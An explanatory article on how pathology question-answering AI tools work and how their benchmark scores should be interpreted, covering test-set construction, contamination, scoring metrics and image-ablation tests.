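# Validating pathology question-answering AI before clinical use: what benchmark results can and cannot show

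## What a pathology question-answering tool does and what its score measures

A pathology question-answering tool takes an image of human tissue and a typed question about it, and returns a written answer. The question might be whether a lesion is malignant, or which further test would help. Researchers call this task visual question answering. The tool uses a vision-language model, an AI model that produces text from images and text. Some tools come from hospital research groups and specialist companies, while others are general assistants that accept images, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers usually report a tool's accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. A hospital considering the tool has to decide how well that score predicts the tool's accuracy on its own patients.

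### From tissue to signed report

Most cancer diagnoses begin with a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue with a needle, an endoscope or a blade. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, laboratory staff then fix the tissue in formalin to stabilize the cells, replace its water with paraffin wax, cut the wax block into very thin sections and mount these on glass. The routine dyes are hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors the material in the cell nucleus blue-purple, and eosin colors most of what surrounds it pink or orange. Before this processing, someone examines a large surgical specimen by eye and chooses the pieces that will go under the microscope, a step called "grossing". If nobody samples a tumor margin, it won't appear on any slide, so neither a pathologist nor an AI tool can find it there.

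Many laboratories now scan each glass slide to make a whole-slide image, a digital copy that often has billions of pixels. Diagnosing from these images is nearly as accurate as using a microscope. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pooled 24 studies and found that diagnoses from the screen and the microscope agreed 98.3% of the time if clinically trivial differences count as agreement, and 92% if they do not. In nearly all of those studies the same pathologist made both readings, so the figures isolate the effect of the screen fairly well.

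Reading a slide is much like following a decision tree. *Computational pathology* (Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biopsy from the esophagus. The pathologist identifies the type of lining, looks for the altered lining known as Barrett's metaplasia, grades how abnormal the cells are, and then checks the rest of the tissue for a second disease. If the H&E slide leaves doubt, the pathologist can order deeper cuts from the block, special stains, molecular tests or immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to color cells that carry a particular protein. Some extra tests are routine whatever the H&E slide looks like. For example, every suspected breast cancer is tested for hormone receptors and the protein HER2, because the results help doctors choose the treatment. The pathologist then combines these findings with the patient's history in a report, which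 has a comments section for other possible diagnoses and tests still to come.

Pathologists' diagnoses depend partly on the patient's clinical history. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, ten pathologists read 99 atypical pigmented skin lesions, first with no clinical information and then with progressively more. They were unanimous on 36 lesions with no information and on 51 with all of it, including photographs of the skin. Each pathologist changed the diagnosis in seven cases on average, and most changes came as soon as they learned the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. A tool that receives only the image lacks clinical information that pathologists normally have.

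Even with all the information, pathologists disagree, mostly where one category of disease shades into the next. In the best-known study of this, by Joann Elmore and colleagues in the US, 115 pathologists read slides from a set of 240 breast biopsies. Overall agreement was 75.3%, according to the evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* The pathologist Andrew Beck noted in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that agreement was 96% on invasive cancer but 48% on atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer.

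Such differences can change what happens to a patient. *Clinical consequences of upfront pathology review in the randomised PORTEC-3 trial* reports that when review pathologists reassessed specimens for this endometrial cancer trial, their findings differed from the original pathology reports on 11% of items and on 20% of tumor grades. Of the 679 discrepancies, 92 made a patient ineligible for the trial. Such differences also complicate scoring an AI tool, because the reference standard (the answer treated as correct and the procedure that established it) is usually a pathologist's judgment. On a borderline lesion, an answer scored as wrong may be one that half of a panel of pathologists would have given.

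### How the model gets from pixels to words

PathChat, built by researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, is a good example because *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its design in detail. An image passes through PathChat's three parts in order.

1. The vision encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector for each, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the visual pattern there. The encoder had learned from more than 100 million unlabeled pieces of slides, and then from 1.18 million images with captions, which brought its vectors into line with the language of pathology.
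2. An adaptor condenses the vectors for the whole image into 128 and converts each to a length of 5,120 numbers. The language model uses vectors of that length for its tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text.
3. The language model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, takes the image tokens together with the tokens of the typed question. It computes which token is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

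The developers first trained only the adaptor, keeping the language model fixed, on about 100,000 captioned images. Then they trained both together on 456,916 instructions, which contained 999,202 question-and-answer turns: conversations, image descriptions, multiple-choice questions and some 83,000 items with no image. At each step, training raised the probability of the next token in the reference answer, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025) expanded the set to 1.13 million instructions and 5.49 million turns for the successor, PathChat+, described in *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology*.

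The third step therefore produces fluent text even if the 128 image tokens lack the detail needed to answer the question. PathChat's developers had to add 8,550 examples to teach the model to decline when a user attached no image or an image of something other than tissue.

### Regions, whole slides and general assistants

PathChat takes as input a region of interest, which is a small part of a slide. A person first searches the slide and cuts out the region they judge relevant. In PathChat's published tests, these regions were roughly 900 to 2,400 pixels wide.

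Other tools take the whole slide. *ALPaCA* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) computes vectors for patches across an entire slide at several magnifications. The difficult step is then the adaptor, which has to compress them into few enough tokens for a language model to handle. The best version combines an adaptor that summarizes the whole slide with one that uses the wording of the question to pick out local detail. A tiny tumor could plausibly get lost in that compression. SlideSeek, which Chen and colleagues built around PathChat+, avoids compressing everything at once. A supervising model starts from a thumbnail and sends other models to inspect promising areas, about 47 per slide on average, until it has enough for a diagnosis and a written report. The risk with this approach is that the search misses the relevant area.

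Even a whole slide often shows only part of a case. Pathologists who checked the 1,641 open questions in the ALPaCA test judged that 284 could not be answered from the slide, typically because they concerned the cancer's stage or the surgical margins. *PlanPath* (2026) extends the task from single slides to whole patients, using software that chooses among several slides and combines the findings. So far it covers kidney and stomach cancer.

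General assistants cannot take in a file of billions of pixels, so the user has to supply a shrunken picture of the slide or a few patches from it. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the stronger assistants of the time, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, did better with patches. This cruder method matters because pathologists already have general assistants. *Chinese Pathologists' Adoption of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026) surveyed 339 pathologists and found that 248 had heard of language models and 64 had used them, most often ChatGPT, though the survey covered writing and research as well as diagnosis.

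### What accuracy counts

Test questions are either closed or open. *A new era in computational pathology* (Chanda, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) defines closed questions as those with predefined answers, such as true/false or multiple choice, while open questions require a free-text answer.

For closed questions, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would give: 50% for true/false, 10% with ten options. A common correction is

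(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 78% becomes 0.76 on ten-option questions but only 0.56 on true/false.

PathChat answered 78.1% of ten-option questions correctly (82 of 105) when it had only the image, and 89.5% when it also had a short clinical history. Those are strong results for a 2024 model, but the test was easier than clinical use would be. A pathologist had picked each image region because it clearly showed features of the disease, and the correct diagnosis was always among the options. The pathologist also wrote the clinical histories already knowing the diagnosis. The score therefore measures how well PathChat recognizes a disease after someone else has located it and narrowed the possible diagnoses to ten.

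Open questions don't give the model a list of options, so someone has to mark the answers. In the PathChat study, two pathologists marked responses to 260 open questions without knowing which model had written them. A response failed if any part of it was invented. PathChat's score of 78.7% covers only the 235 questions for which the pathologists agreed, after discussion, on every model's response. It excludes the 25 questions where they still disagreed about at least one response. The marking rule can also change the score substantially. On 150 slides with regions already selected, PathChat+ named the right disease as its first choice 80.0% of the time and included it among its three suggestions 93.3% of the time.

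Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could tell benign tumors from malignant ones. GPT-5 mistook malignant tumors for benign ones 33.5% of the time and benign tumors for malignant ones 10.7% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 8.9% and 19.6%, respectively. Newer versions of both models have since appeared and may behave differently. Still, two tools with the same accuracy can tend toward opposite mistakes, and which mistake is worse depends on what the tool is used for.

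### One wrong answer in three jobs

The formal name for the job is the intended use, a statement of who uses the tool, on which specimens, for which decision and with what human check. The same software could have any of three:

- answering a pathologist's question about a region that the pathologist has chosen;
- checking slides that a pathologist has read as benign, in case of a missed cancer;
- drafting a diagnosis for the pathologist to edit and sign.

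Suppose that a prostate biopsy contains one small cluster of cancerous glands, and that the tool's answer is "benign".

In the first job, the pathologist is already looking at the cluster, and presumably asked because something about it seemed odd. They can check a wrong answer against what they see, and immunohistochemistry may resolve the question. The harm comes if the pathologist skips that stain because of the answer.

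As a check, the tool gives its answer after the pathologist has missed the cluster. The cancer stays missed, which is bad, but the patient is no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. (That holds only while pathologists read as carefully as before. If they speed up because they think there is a safety net, the tool is causing misses of its own.)

A wrong answer is most dangerous when the tool drafts the diagnosis, because it reads the slide before the pathologist does. If it writes that the tissue is benign, perhaps with pictures of the areas that support that conclusion, a busy pathologist may look at those areas, agree and sign. Possibly nobody looks at the cluster of cancer cells, and the cancer goes untreated.

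A benchmark result therefore supports some uses much better than others. PathChat's multiple-choice score is relevant to the first job. It is weak evidence for a drafting tool, which has to find the abnormal area itself, and almost no evidence for a checking tool, whose entire task is to find what a person overlooked.

Whatever the use, a long chain of evidence separates a benchmark score from a benefit to patients, and a good result at one link does not guarantee the next:

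1. The benchmark score establishes how often the tool gives the reference answer to a fixed set of questions.
2. Asking the same questions without the image reveals how much of that accuracy depends on the tissue.
3. Rewording the questions and altering the images in harmless ways tests whether the answers hold steady.
4. An external cohort, meaning cases from an institution that supplied no data for building the model, tests whether accuracy survives a change of patients, stains and scanners.
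5. Pathologists' results on those same cases give the accuracy something to be compared with.
6. In a reader study, pathologists judge cases with and without the tool, and the difference is its effect on their diagnoses.
7. Live use, ideally after a silent trial in which staff record the output but hide it from those treating the patient, exposes what Sandle (2026), in *AI helps pathologists spot prostate cancer faster*, notes that historical data cannot fully capture: how clinicians interact with the software and how it performs in a working laboratory.
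8. Only follow-up of patients can establish that the changed diagnoses led to better treatment and better health.

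## Check how the public test sets were built and scored

How much a hospital can learn from a benchmark score depends largely on who wrote the questions and how the answers were marked. According to *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), most comparisons of tools that read single images use three public sets: PathVQA, Quilt-VQA and PathMMU. The PathChat scores above come from PathQABench. SlideBench, WSI-VQA, WSI-Bench and MultiPathQA contain questions about whole slides. The table combines published counts with the comparison of authorship and review in *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

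| Set | Size | Source | Who wrote and checked the questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 32,799 questions, 4,998 images | Two textbooks and an online teaching library | Software turned captions into questions; the developers proofread them | Half yes/no, half open |
| Quilt-VQA | 1,283 questions, 985 images | YouTube teaching videos | The narrators asked them; GPT-4 extracted them and the developers checked them | 940 open, 343 closed |
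| PathMMU | 33,428 questions, 24,067 images | Papers, atlases, Twitter, YouTube, older image collections | GPT-4V wrote most; seven pathologists reviewed the validation and test questions | Multiple choice |
| PathQABench | 105 closed and 260 open questions, 105 regions | TCGA and one hospital's archive | A pathologist chose the regions and wrote the questions | Ten options, or open |
| SlideBench | 7,827 questions on 734 TCGA slides; 7,274 on 1,058 breast cancer patients | TCGA reports; labels of a biopsy collection (BCNB) | GPT-4 wrote the TCGA questions and five pathologists reviewed them; templates supplied the rest | Multiple choice |
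| WSI-VQA | 8,672 questions, 977 slides | TCGA breast cancer reports | Language models and templates; partial expert review | 4,535 closed, 4,137 open |
| WSI-Bench | 179,569 questions, 9,850 slides, training part included | TCGA reports | A language model; partial expert review | One slide per question, in a 3 × 11 grid of tasks |
| MultiPathQA | 934 questions | Whole slides | Mixed, some by pathologists; partial expert review | One slide per question, diagnosis included |

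The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public US collection of tumor slides and reports. Developers use it for both training and testing, which causes some of the problems described below.

### Questions from captions and videos

He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *PathVQA* by writing grammar rules that turn captions into questions. A caption stating that microscopy shows coagulative necrosis of the bowel wall becomes a question about whether microscopy shows it, with the answer "yes". To get a question with the answer "no", the software replaces the finding with a random phrase from another caption. Anyone who knows some pathology can probably reject many of those phrases without seeing the image. The rules also produce questions that no image could answer, such as "When are most scars gone?", which came from a caption stating that most scars are gone after a year of abstinence.

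PathVQA's developers proofread every question for language and consistency, apparently without a pathologist. Lu and colleagues, the PathChat team, audited the set by hand and found many kinds of low-quality question. *Quilt-LLaVA* (Seyfioglu, Ikezogwo and colleagues, 2024) found the same question repeated in different words, sometimes with contradictory answers. Much of PathVQA also doesn't concern routine slides. *Path-RAG* (2024) counted 849 images in the test set's open questions, of which only 308 were H&E-stained pathology images.

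Unless pathologists have reviewed the reference answers, a tool's right and wrong answers are both hard to interpret. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect tool would score about 90%. A worse tool that had learned recurring patterns from the set's training questions might score higher.

Quilt-VQA has more natural questions. Seyfioglu and colleagues searched the transcripts of teaching videos for question marks, used GPT-4 to extract the questions that narrators asked and then answered, and checked the results by hand. They counted 228 of the 1,283 questions as needing only general medical knowledge.

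Teaching material is a poor sample of a laboratory's work, even if the questions are carefully written. Lecturers and textbook authors pick images that show a feature clearly. A tool's accuracy on these images is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on borderline lesions, where pathologists disagree, or on badly cut or faintly stained slides.

The mix of answers is artificial too. PathVQA has almost equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. How often a tool's cancer calls are right depends on how common cancer is among the samples. For a tool that correctly classifies 90% of cancers and 90% of benign samples, 90% of cancer calls are right when half the samples are cancers, but only 32% are right when 5% of the samples are cancers.

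Sun, Wu and colleagues built *PathMMU* much more carefully. They had GPT-4V expand each caption into a detailed description of the image and then write three multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 could guess the answers to more than 60% of these without the image, so the team gave the text alone to four language models and dropped every question that at least three of them got right. Seven pathologists then tried the remaining validation and test questions. They removed any that could be answered without the image, could not be answered from the image, had the wrong answer marked as correct or seemed odd for a pathology exam.

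That left 710 validation and 9,677 test questions. The other 23,041, more than two thirds of the set, are for training and had no such review. A developer who reports results on "expert-validated" PathMMU should therefore say which part was used. Even the reviewed part is open to dispute. Two groups of pathologists averaged 71.8% on a sample of 1,156 test questions. Some of their misses must reflect hard images or unfamiliar specialties, and some may reflect debatable reference answers, but the score alone doesn't show how many had each cause.

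A model's score also depends on whether it was trained on the benchmark's own training questions. InstructBLIP FLAN-T5-XL, a small general model, scored 31.8% on the PathMMU test set. After training on PathMMU's training questions, it scored 53.3%, ahead of GPT-4V's 49.8%. On the questions that came from older image collections, its score rose from 23.1% to 60.8%. All these models are now old, but it is still true that when only one of two models has trained on a benchmark's training questions, the difference between their scores mostly reflects that training.

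### Regions that someone has already chosen

PathQABench avoids several of these faults. Its reference diagnoses came from the pathologists who worked up the original cases, who had the other slides and the patient's record and could order immunohistochemistry. Lu and colleagues also kept every case out of PathChat's training.

The drawback is a small test set. With 105 questions, sampling error alone gives PathChat's 78.1% a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 86%. A score based on many questions can also be less precise than it looks. SlideBench's 7,827 TCGA questions cover only 734 slides, so a tool that misreads one slide can get ten answers wrong. The number of patients is usually a better guide to precision than the number of questions.

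In all four single-image sets, as in PathChat's tests, someone has already found the relevant tissue, so none of them tests whether a model can find it on a whole slide. PathMMU's images average about 900 by 700 pixels, and a slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels could hold nearly 16,000 of them.

### Questions from pathology reports

Whole-slide test sets require searching the slide, at least in principle. Pathologists would need years to write thousands of questions about slides, so developers usually have a language model write them from the pathology reports in TCGA.

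A pathology report includes information that its slide doesn't show, such as lymph node findings and the results of other stains. In *CTIS-QA*, Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found question sets of this kind that contained invented content, questions that gave away their own answers, and questions that needed no image. For their own breast cancer set, pathologists drew up 38 candidate questions and kept the 20 they considered both useful and answerable from the slide. Those 20 still include estrogen receptor status, which laboratories determine with a separate stain, and lymph node category, which depends on tissue that may be on another slide. The pathologists who rejected 284 of ALPaCA's open questions had also found questions that couldn't be answered from the slide.

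Chen, Wang and colleagues (*SlideChat*, 2024) filtered SlideBench's GPT-4-generated questions much as the PathMMU team did, using four language models and then five pathologists. About 30% of the TCGA questions still concern treatment, biomarkers, risk factors or prognosis, where general knowledge helps a lot. The correct answers are also unevenly spread across the four letters. On a sample of 1,227 questions, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that always choosing the most common letter would score 40.7%, well above the 25% expected from an even spread. They also found that SlideChat, the model built alongside SlideBench, did almost as well without the slide.

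Chen, Wang and colleagues put 80% of the TCGA slides that had their own report into SlideChat's training set and 20% into SlideBench. Both parts come from the same ten TCGA collections, and GPT-4 wrote the questions for both. A high score on the 20% shows that the model can answer similar questions about similar slides, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital with other scanners, stains and patients.

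SlideChat scored 81.2% on the TCGA questions and 54.1% on the breast biopsies from outside TCGA. The questions differed as well as the hospitals, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of changing hospitals. Three of the seven biopsy tasks require identifying receptor status, which pathologists do not normally read from an H&E slide. The developers give 24.4% as the score for random answers on the biopsies, but guessing among the answer options they list should score about 38%, so 54.1% is a weaker result than their baseline suggests.

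The developers showed this more clearly when they removed the component that combines information across the slide. Accuracy stayed at 81.2% on the TCGA questions but fell from 54.1% to 45.5% on the biopsies. Someone who tested only on TCGA would have concluded that the component did not help.

### Contamination and secret answers

Contamination means that test images, questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is worst when the model was trained on the questions together with their answers. Training on an image with its original caption may help the model nearly as much, since PathVQA's answers are often phrases from the caption.

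Test images can end up in a tool's training data by accident. PathVQA, Quilt-VQA and PathMMU take their images from textbooks, papers, videos and social media, and developers collect training data from the same kinds of places. For example, *Quilt-1M* (2023) is a training collection drawn from 1,087 hours of teaching videos on YouTube. Quilt-VQA uses videos from that project, and about a fifth of PathMMU comes from Quilt-1M. If a tool was trained on Quilt-1M, its training data may therefore include a test image along with the lecturer's explanation of it.

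Whole-slide sets have a similar problem. Each team divides TCGA in its own way, so one team's test slides can be another's training slides. The reports are also public, so a general language model's training data may include them.

Outsiders cannot check whether most commercial models were trained on the test questions or images. Lu and colleagues did not know how much pathology material from the internet was in GPT-4V's training data, so they cut new regions from TCGA slides instead of using published pictures. This lowers the risk that the model was trained on the test images but does not remove it. A model cannot have memorized questions published after its training cutoff, but its training data may well include the images.

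A sequestered answer key is a stronger protection. The organizers keep the reference answers to themselves, developers submit their model's responses, and the organizers return a score. Developers then can't train on the key or look up the answers. But there are several things that secrecy does not prevent:

- If the questions come from published captions, the answers are already public in another form.
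- A developer who submits many versions and keeps the best will gain a few points by luck, and will slowly fit the model to the hidden answers.
- Wrong reference answers stay wrong, and are harder for outsiders to notice.
- A secret set of textbook images is still a set of textbook images.

It is safer to keep the images secret as well. PathQABench does this with its 53 cases from the developers' own hospital. But patient-data rules kept those cases off outside servers, so GPT-4V could be tested only on the public half of the test. A hospital that tests a cloud-based tool on its own archive will face the same problem.

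### How software marks open answers

Pathologists marked PathChat's open answers, but that is slow and expensive, so most developers use software.

The oldest methods count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. For PathVQA, He and colleagues used three such methods. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. Seyfioglu and colleagues used recall alone, which favors long answers because extra words don't lower the score.

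Suppose that the reference is "evidence of malignancy" and the tool answers "no evidence of malignancy". Three of the answer's four words are in the reference, so precision is 3/4. All three reference words are in the answer, so recall is 3/3. Then

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 1) ÷ (0.75 + 1) = 0.86

BLEU scores the wrong answer at 0.75 when based on single words and 0.71 when pairs of words are included. Only exact match scores it at 0. A tool that correctly answers "carcinoma is present" shares no words with the reference and gets 0 on every measure. Preparing the text can make scoring worse, because many programs first delete very common words, as He and colleagues did, and standard lists of such words often include "no". Deleting "no" makes the wrong answer identical to the reference, so even exact match gives full marks to an answer that misses a cancer.

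Embedding similarity is meant to recognize synonyms. BERTScore, the best-known version, represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can give an answer credit for "carcinoma" when the reference says "malignancy". However, texts about the same subject in the same style tend to have similar vectors even if they report different findings.

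Chen, Meng and Su (2026), in *PathGLS*, tested several metrics on reports with deliberate errors. They altered captions from Quilt-1M to create one group with invented visual findings and another with faulty logic, and compared both with a control group. Their own metric, PathGLS, needs no reference answer. Its grounding score is the average match between each clinical term in the report and the piece of the image that fits it best. Its logic score is based on contradictions within the report.

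| Metric | Control | Invented findings | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| RadGraph (clinical findings and their relations) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| PathGLS grounding | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| PathGLS logic | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

BERTScore barely changed when findings were invented, but RadGraph, another older metric, fell by 39%, almost as much as the grounding score, which fell by 40%. Averages can also hide serious individual failures. One altered report reversed the meaning of the original and still got a BLEU score of 0.78.

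This was the developers' own test, and some of the invented findings were absurd, such as a description of the outer layer of the skin as a shield of violet glass. A tool in use is more likely to name a plausible but wrong cell type, which is presumably harder to catch. The grounding score also covers only what a report mentions, so leaving out a tumor may not lower the score.

The third approach is to use a language model as the judge. It can handle negation and synonyms, so it should score the malignancy example correctly with ease, but its scores depend heavily on its instructions. In the Quilt-LLaVA study, GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a wrong answer could gain points for being detailed. In the SlideChat study, GPT-4 compared the model's slide descriptions with references that GPT-4 had written from the reports. Any mistake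 in a reference would then count against a model that described the slide correctly.

Developers can check an automatic judge by having people grade a sample of the same responses. In *CaseScope*, the judge combined a language model with a lookup of disease names, and its grades matched blinded grades exactly on 80.5% of 297 responses. It was also stricter, with an average score of 0.32 against 0.49 for the blinded grades. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, since the same answers can score much higher or lower depending on who grades them.

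### What a high score does support

Benchmark scores are good evidence of how models rank on that benchmark if all the models were tested under the same conditions and the gaps between their scores are larger than sampling error. There is some evidence that rankings carry over to new material better than scores do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 32 models on ten-option diagnosis questions, using cases from a residency teaching library and from published atlases. The models ranked similarly on both sources (rank correlation 0.83), but on diseases that appear in both, the commercial models scored 13 points lower on the atlas cases. Both sources are teaching material, so the order might change more on hospital cases.

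A benchmark can also rule out a very weak model before a hospital spends pathologists' time testing it. OpenFlamingo2-9B, an early open model, scored 24.2% on PathMMU, where random choice gave 23.7%.

It is worth checking why a model failed before dismissing it. GPT-4V scored 25% on PathQABench's public images, but it answered only 28 of the 52 questions, and its refusals were counted as errors. On the 28 it answered, its accuracy was about 46%, still well below PathChat's. GPT-4o scored exactly zero on SlideBench's biopsy questions when it received shrunken pictures of the slides. Blind guessing would have done better, so it probably refused or gave answers that the scoring software could not read.

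For a published score, the following checks catch most of the problems above:

1. Find the exact model version, and whether its developers trained it on the benchmark's training questions, images or sources.
2. Find which part of the benchmark they used, how many patients it covers and what share of the images are H&E slides.
3. See whether pathologists reviewed those particular questions and answers.
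4. Note what the tool received: a chosen region, a shrunken slide or the whole slide, and with or without a clinical history.
5. Compare the score with random guessing and with always giving the commonest answer.
6. For open questions, find out who or what marked the answers, whether pathologists checked a sample, and how refusals counted.
7. Look for a confidence interval, and for a test by someone other than the developer.

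## Test whether the answers depend on the image

PathMMU's developers screened out questions that language models or pathologists could answer without the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports results for 18 models tested with and without images. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro still answered 50.5% of the remaining test questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for random choice.

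Screening the questions is not enough, so evaluators should also run them again with the image removed or changed. This takes computing time but no new cases.

### How to run the test

| Run | What changes | If the tool relies on the image | If it relies on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right image | Nothing | Sets the score to compare with | Sets the score to compare with |
| No image | The tool gets only the text | Accuracy falls to about the level of guessing, or the tool asks for the image | Accuracy barely changes |
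| Blank image | A plain picture replaces the tissue | As with no image | Accuracy barely changes |
| Another patient's image | The new image has a different correct answer | Answers change to fit the new image | Answers stay the same |
| Shifted options | Each option moves along by one letter | The tool picks the same option under its new letter | Accuracy may fall, if the tool had favored certain letters |
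| "None of the above" | This replaces the correct option | The tool picks it | The tool picks one of the wrong options |

Accuracy in the second run is the text-only baseline. The image gain is accuracy with the right image minus this baseline. Both scores also need to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If every slide comes with the same question and options, the text can't help a tool tell slides apart, so without using the image it could beat that accuracy only by chance.

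The wording of the prompt affects the baseline. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either unchanged or with an added instruction saying that the image was missing and asking the model to guess. Accuracy was lower in most categories with the added instruction. An evaluator who uses such an instruction may therefore get a baseline that is too low and an image gain that is too high.

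Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers. On a sample of PathMMU questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9.0% with blank images and about 35% with images from other questions. Random choice would have given 23%, so the model probably declined to answer most of the questions with blank images. A pathologist would want it to decline, but the refusals make the blank-image score useless as a baseline.

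Many models answer even when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several others about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When they asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose a pathology slide that wasn't there, it named a disease more often than it called the tissue normal or gave no diagnosis. A failed upload could therefore produce a convincing cancer diagnosis, so a tool is worth testing without an image even if its image gain is large.

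### How much of the score comes from the image

The PathBind team used five public question sets: PathMMU, PathVQA, Quilt-VQA and the pathology parts of two general medical sets. The 18 models were GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Pro, five models tuned on medical or pathology data, and 11 open general models. The table shows results for eight of them. Its right half covers PathBind, the filtered benchmark the team built, which is described below.

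| Model | Public sets: with image | Without | Image gain | PathBind: with image | Without | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.0% | 53.5% | 22.5 | 76.5% | 54.2% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 46.9% | 21.2 | 74.1% | 50.0% | 24.1 |
| PathGen-LLaVA (pathology) | 57.8% | 48.0% | 9.8 | 62.8% | 45.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.3% | 38.0% | 18.3 | 60.6% | 34.7% | 25.9 |
| Patho-R1 (pathology) | 55.4% | 43.8% | 11.6 | 63.6% | 45.6% | 18.0 |
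| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0% | 34.4% | 12.6 | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 |
| Quilt-LLaVA (pathology) | 46.1% | 39.7% | 6.4 | 47.6% | 38.9% | 8.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 32.1% | 9.2 | 46.1% | 36.1% | 10.0 |
| Random choice | 32.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

Gemini-3-Pro's 76.0% on the public sets has three parts. Random choice would give 32.2 points. The text raises that to 53.5, which adds 21.3 points, and the image adds the last 22.5. The image's share of the accuracy above chance is

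(76.0 − 53.5) ÷ (76.0 − 32.2) = 22.5 ÷ 43.8 = 51%

About half of what Gemini-3-Pro achieved beyond guessing came from the image. (PathMMU counts twice in these averages, as a small sample and as the full test, but counting it once gives almost the same share.) Its image gain was also the largest of the 18 on the public sets. A high text-only baseline doesn't mean that a model is poor at reading images, since the strongest models were good at both answering without the image and using it.

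The image gain differs widely between question sets, which the average doesn't show. On Quilt-VQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 48.7% without the image, slightly below chance for yes/no questions, so the image accounts for all of its accuracy above chance. On the OmniMedVQA questions, the image accounts for only about a third of its accuracy above chance. The gain depends on the questions as much as on the model, so measuring it on one set doesn't establish it for another.

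Substituting other images gives a stricter test. On the PathMMU sample, PathGen-LLaVA scored about 51% with no image or a blank one, about 57% with an image from a different question, and 62.6% with the right image. About half of its apparent gain from the image came from having any picture, even a wrong one. Perhaps the model works better when the input resembles its training data. Patho-R1 scored 63.1% with the right image, 47.8% with none and about 44% with a wrong one. The wrong image lowered its score slightly compared with no image, which is good evidence that the model was using the content of the image.

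*PathVLM-Eval* (Gilal, Zegour and colleagues, 2025) tested an older general model, Qwen2-VL-72B, on PathMMU questions with images degraded in steps. The model still answered many questions correctly when the images were completely black, though fewer than with the originals. It did better with lightly blurred images than with heavily blurred ones, so fine detail seems to have helped.

### Does pathology training make models rely less on the image?

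The PathBind team argue that pathology training can improve a model's answers without a matching improvement in its use of the image, an effect they call the "domain training illusion". Their main example is Patho-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on pathology, which several of them helped build. On the PathMMU sample, the training raised accuracy from 51.6% to 63.1% with images and from 30.5% to 47.8% without them, so the accuracy gained from having the image fell from 21.1 percentage points to 15.3.

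This is weaker evidence than it looks. On the full PathMMU test, which is much larger, the image gain rose slightly, from 17.7 points to 18.3. A model that gets more questions right from the text also has fewer left for the image to correct. One way to allow for this is to divide the image gain by the share of questions that the model missed without the image:

| Model | Small sample | Full test |
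|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 ÷ 69.5 = 30% | 17.7 ÷ 69.0 = 26% |
| Patho-R1 | 15.3 ÷ 52.2 = 29% | 18.3 ÷ 55.4 = 33% |

On this measure, Patho-R1 did about as well as its base model on the small sample and better on the full test. Training seems to have improved both its guessing and its use of images. But the developers' accuracy figures overstate how much better it became at reading tissue.

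The team also measured attention in ten models. Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it processes each token. They used PathVG, a set of images in which a box marks the region that a phrase describes. For each phrase, they averaged the weights over the middle third of the model's layers and selected the 20% of the image with the most attention. They then divided the area shared by this region and the box by the total area the two cover.

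On one of the set's two parts, the overlap was 18.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14.9% for Patho-R1. Patho-R1's marked region also covered less of the box, 51.0% against 61.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In all the models, attention was spread almost evenly over the image, and in most it changed little when the researchers substituted a phrase from a different image.

Low overlap is partly a result of the method itself. In the team's set of 500 boxed regions, the median box covers 4.8% of the image. Even if the marked region contained all of a box that size, the overlap would be only 4.8 ÷ 20 = 24%. The researchers acknowledge that attention tends to spread out and that models trained to draw boxes have an advantage, so they put more weight on comparisons between a tuned model and its base model.

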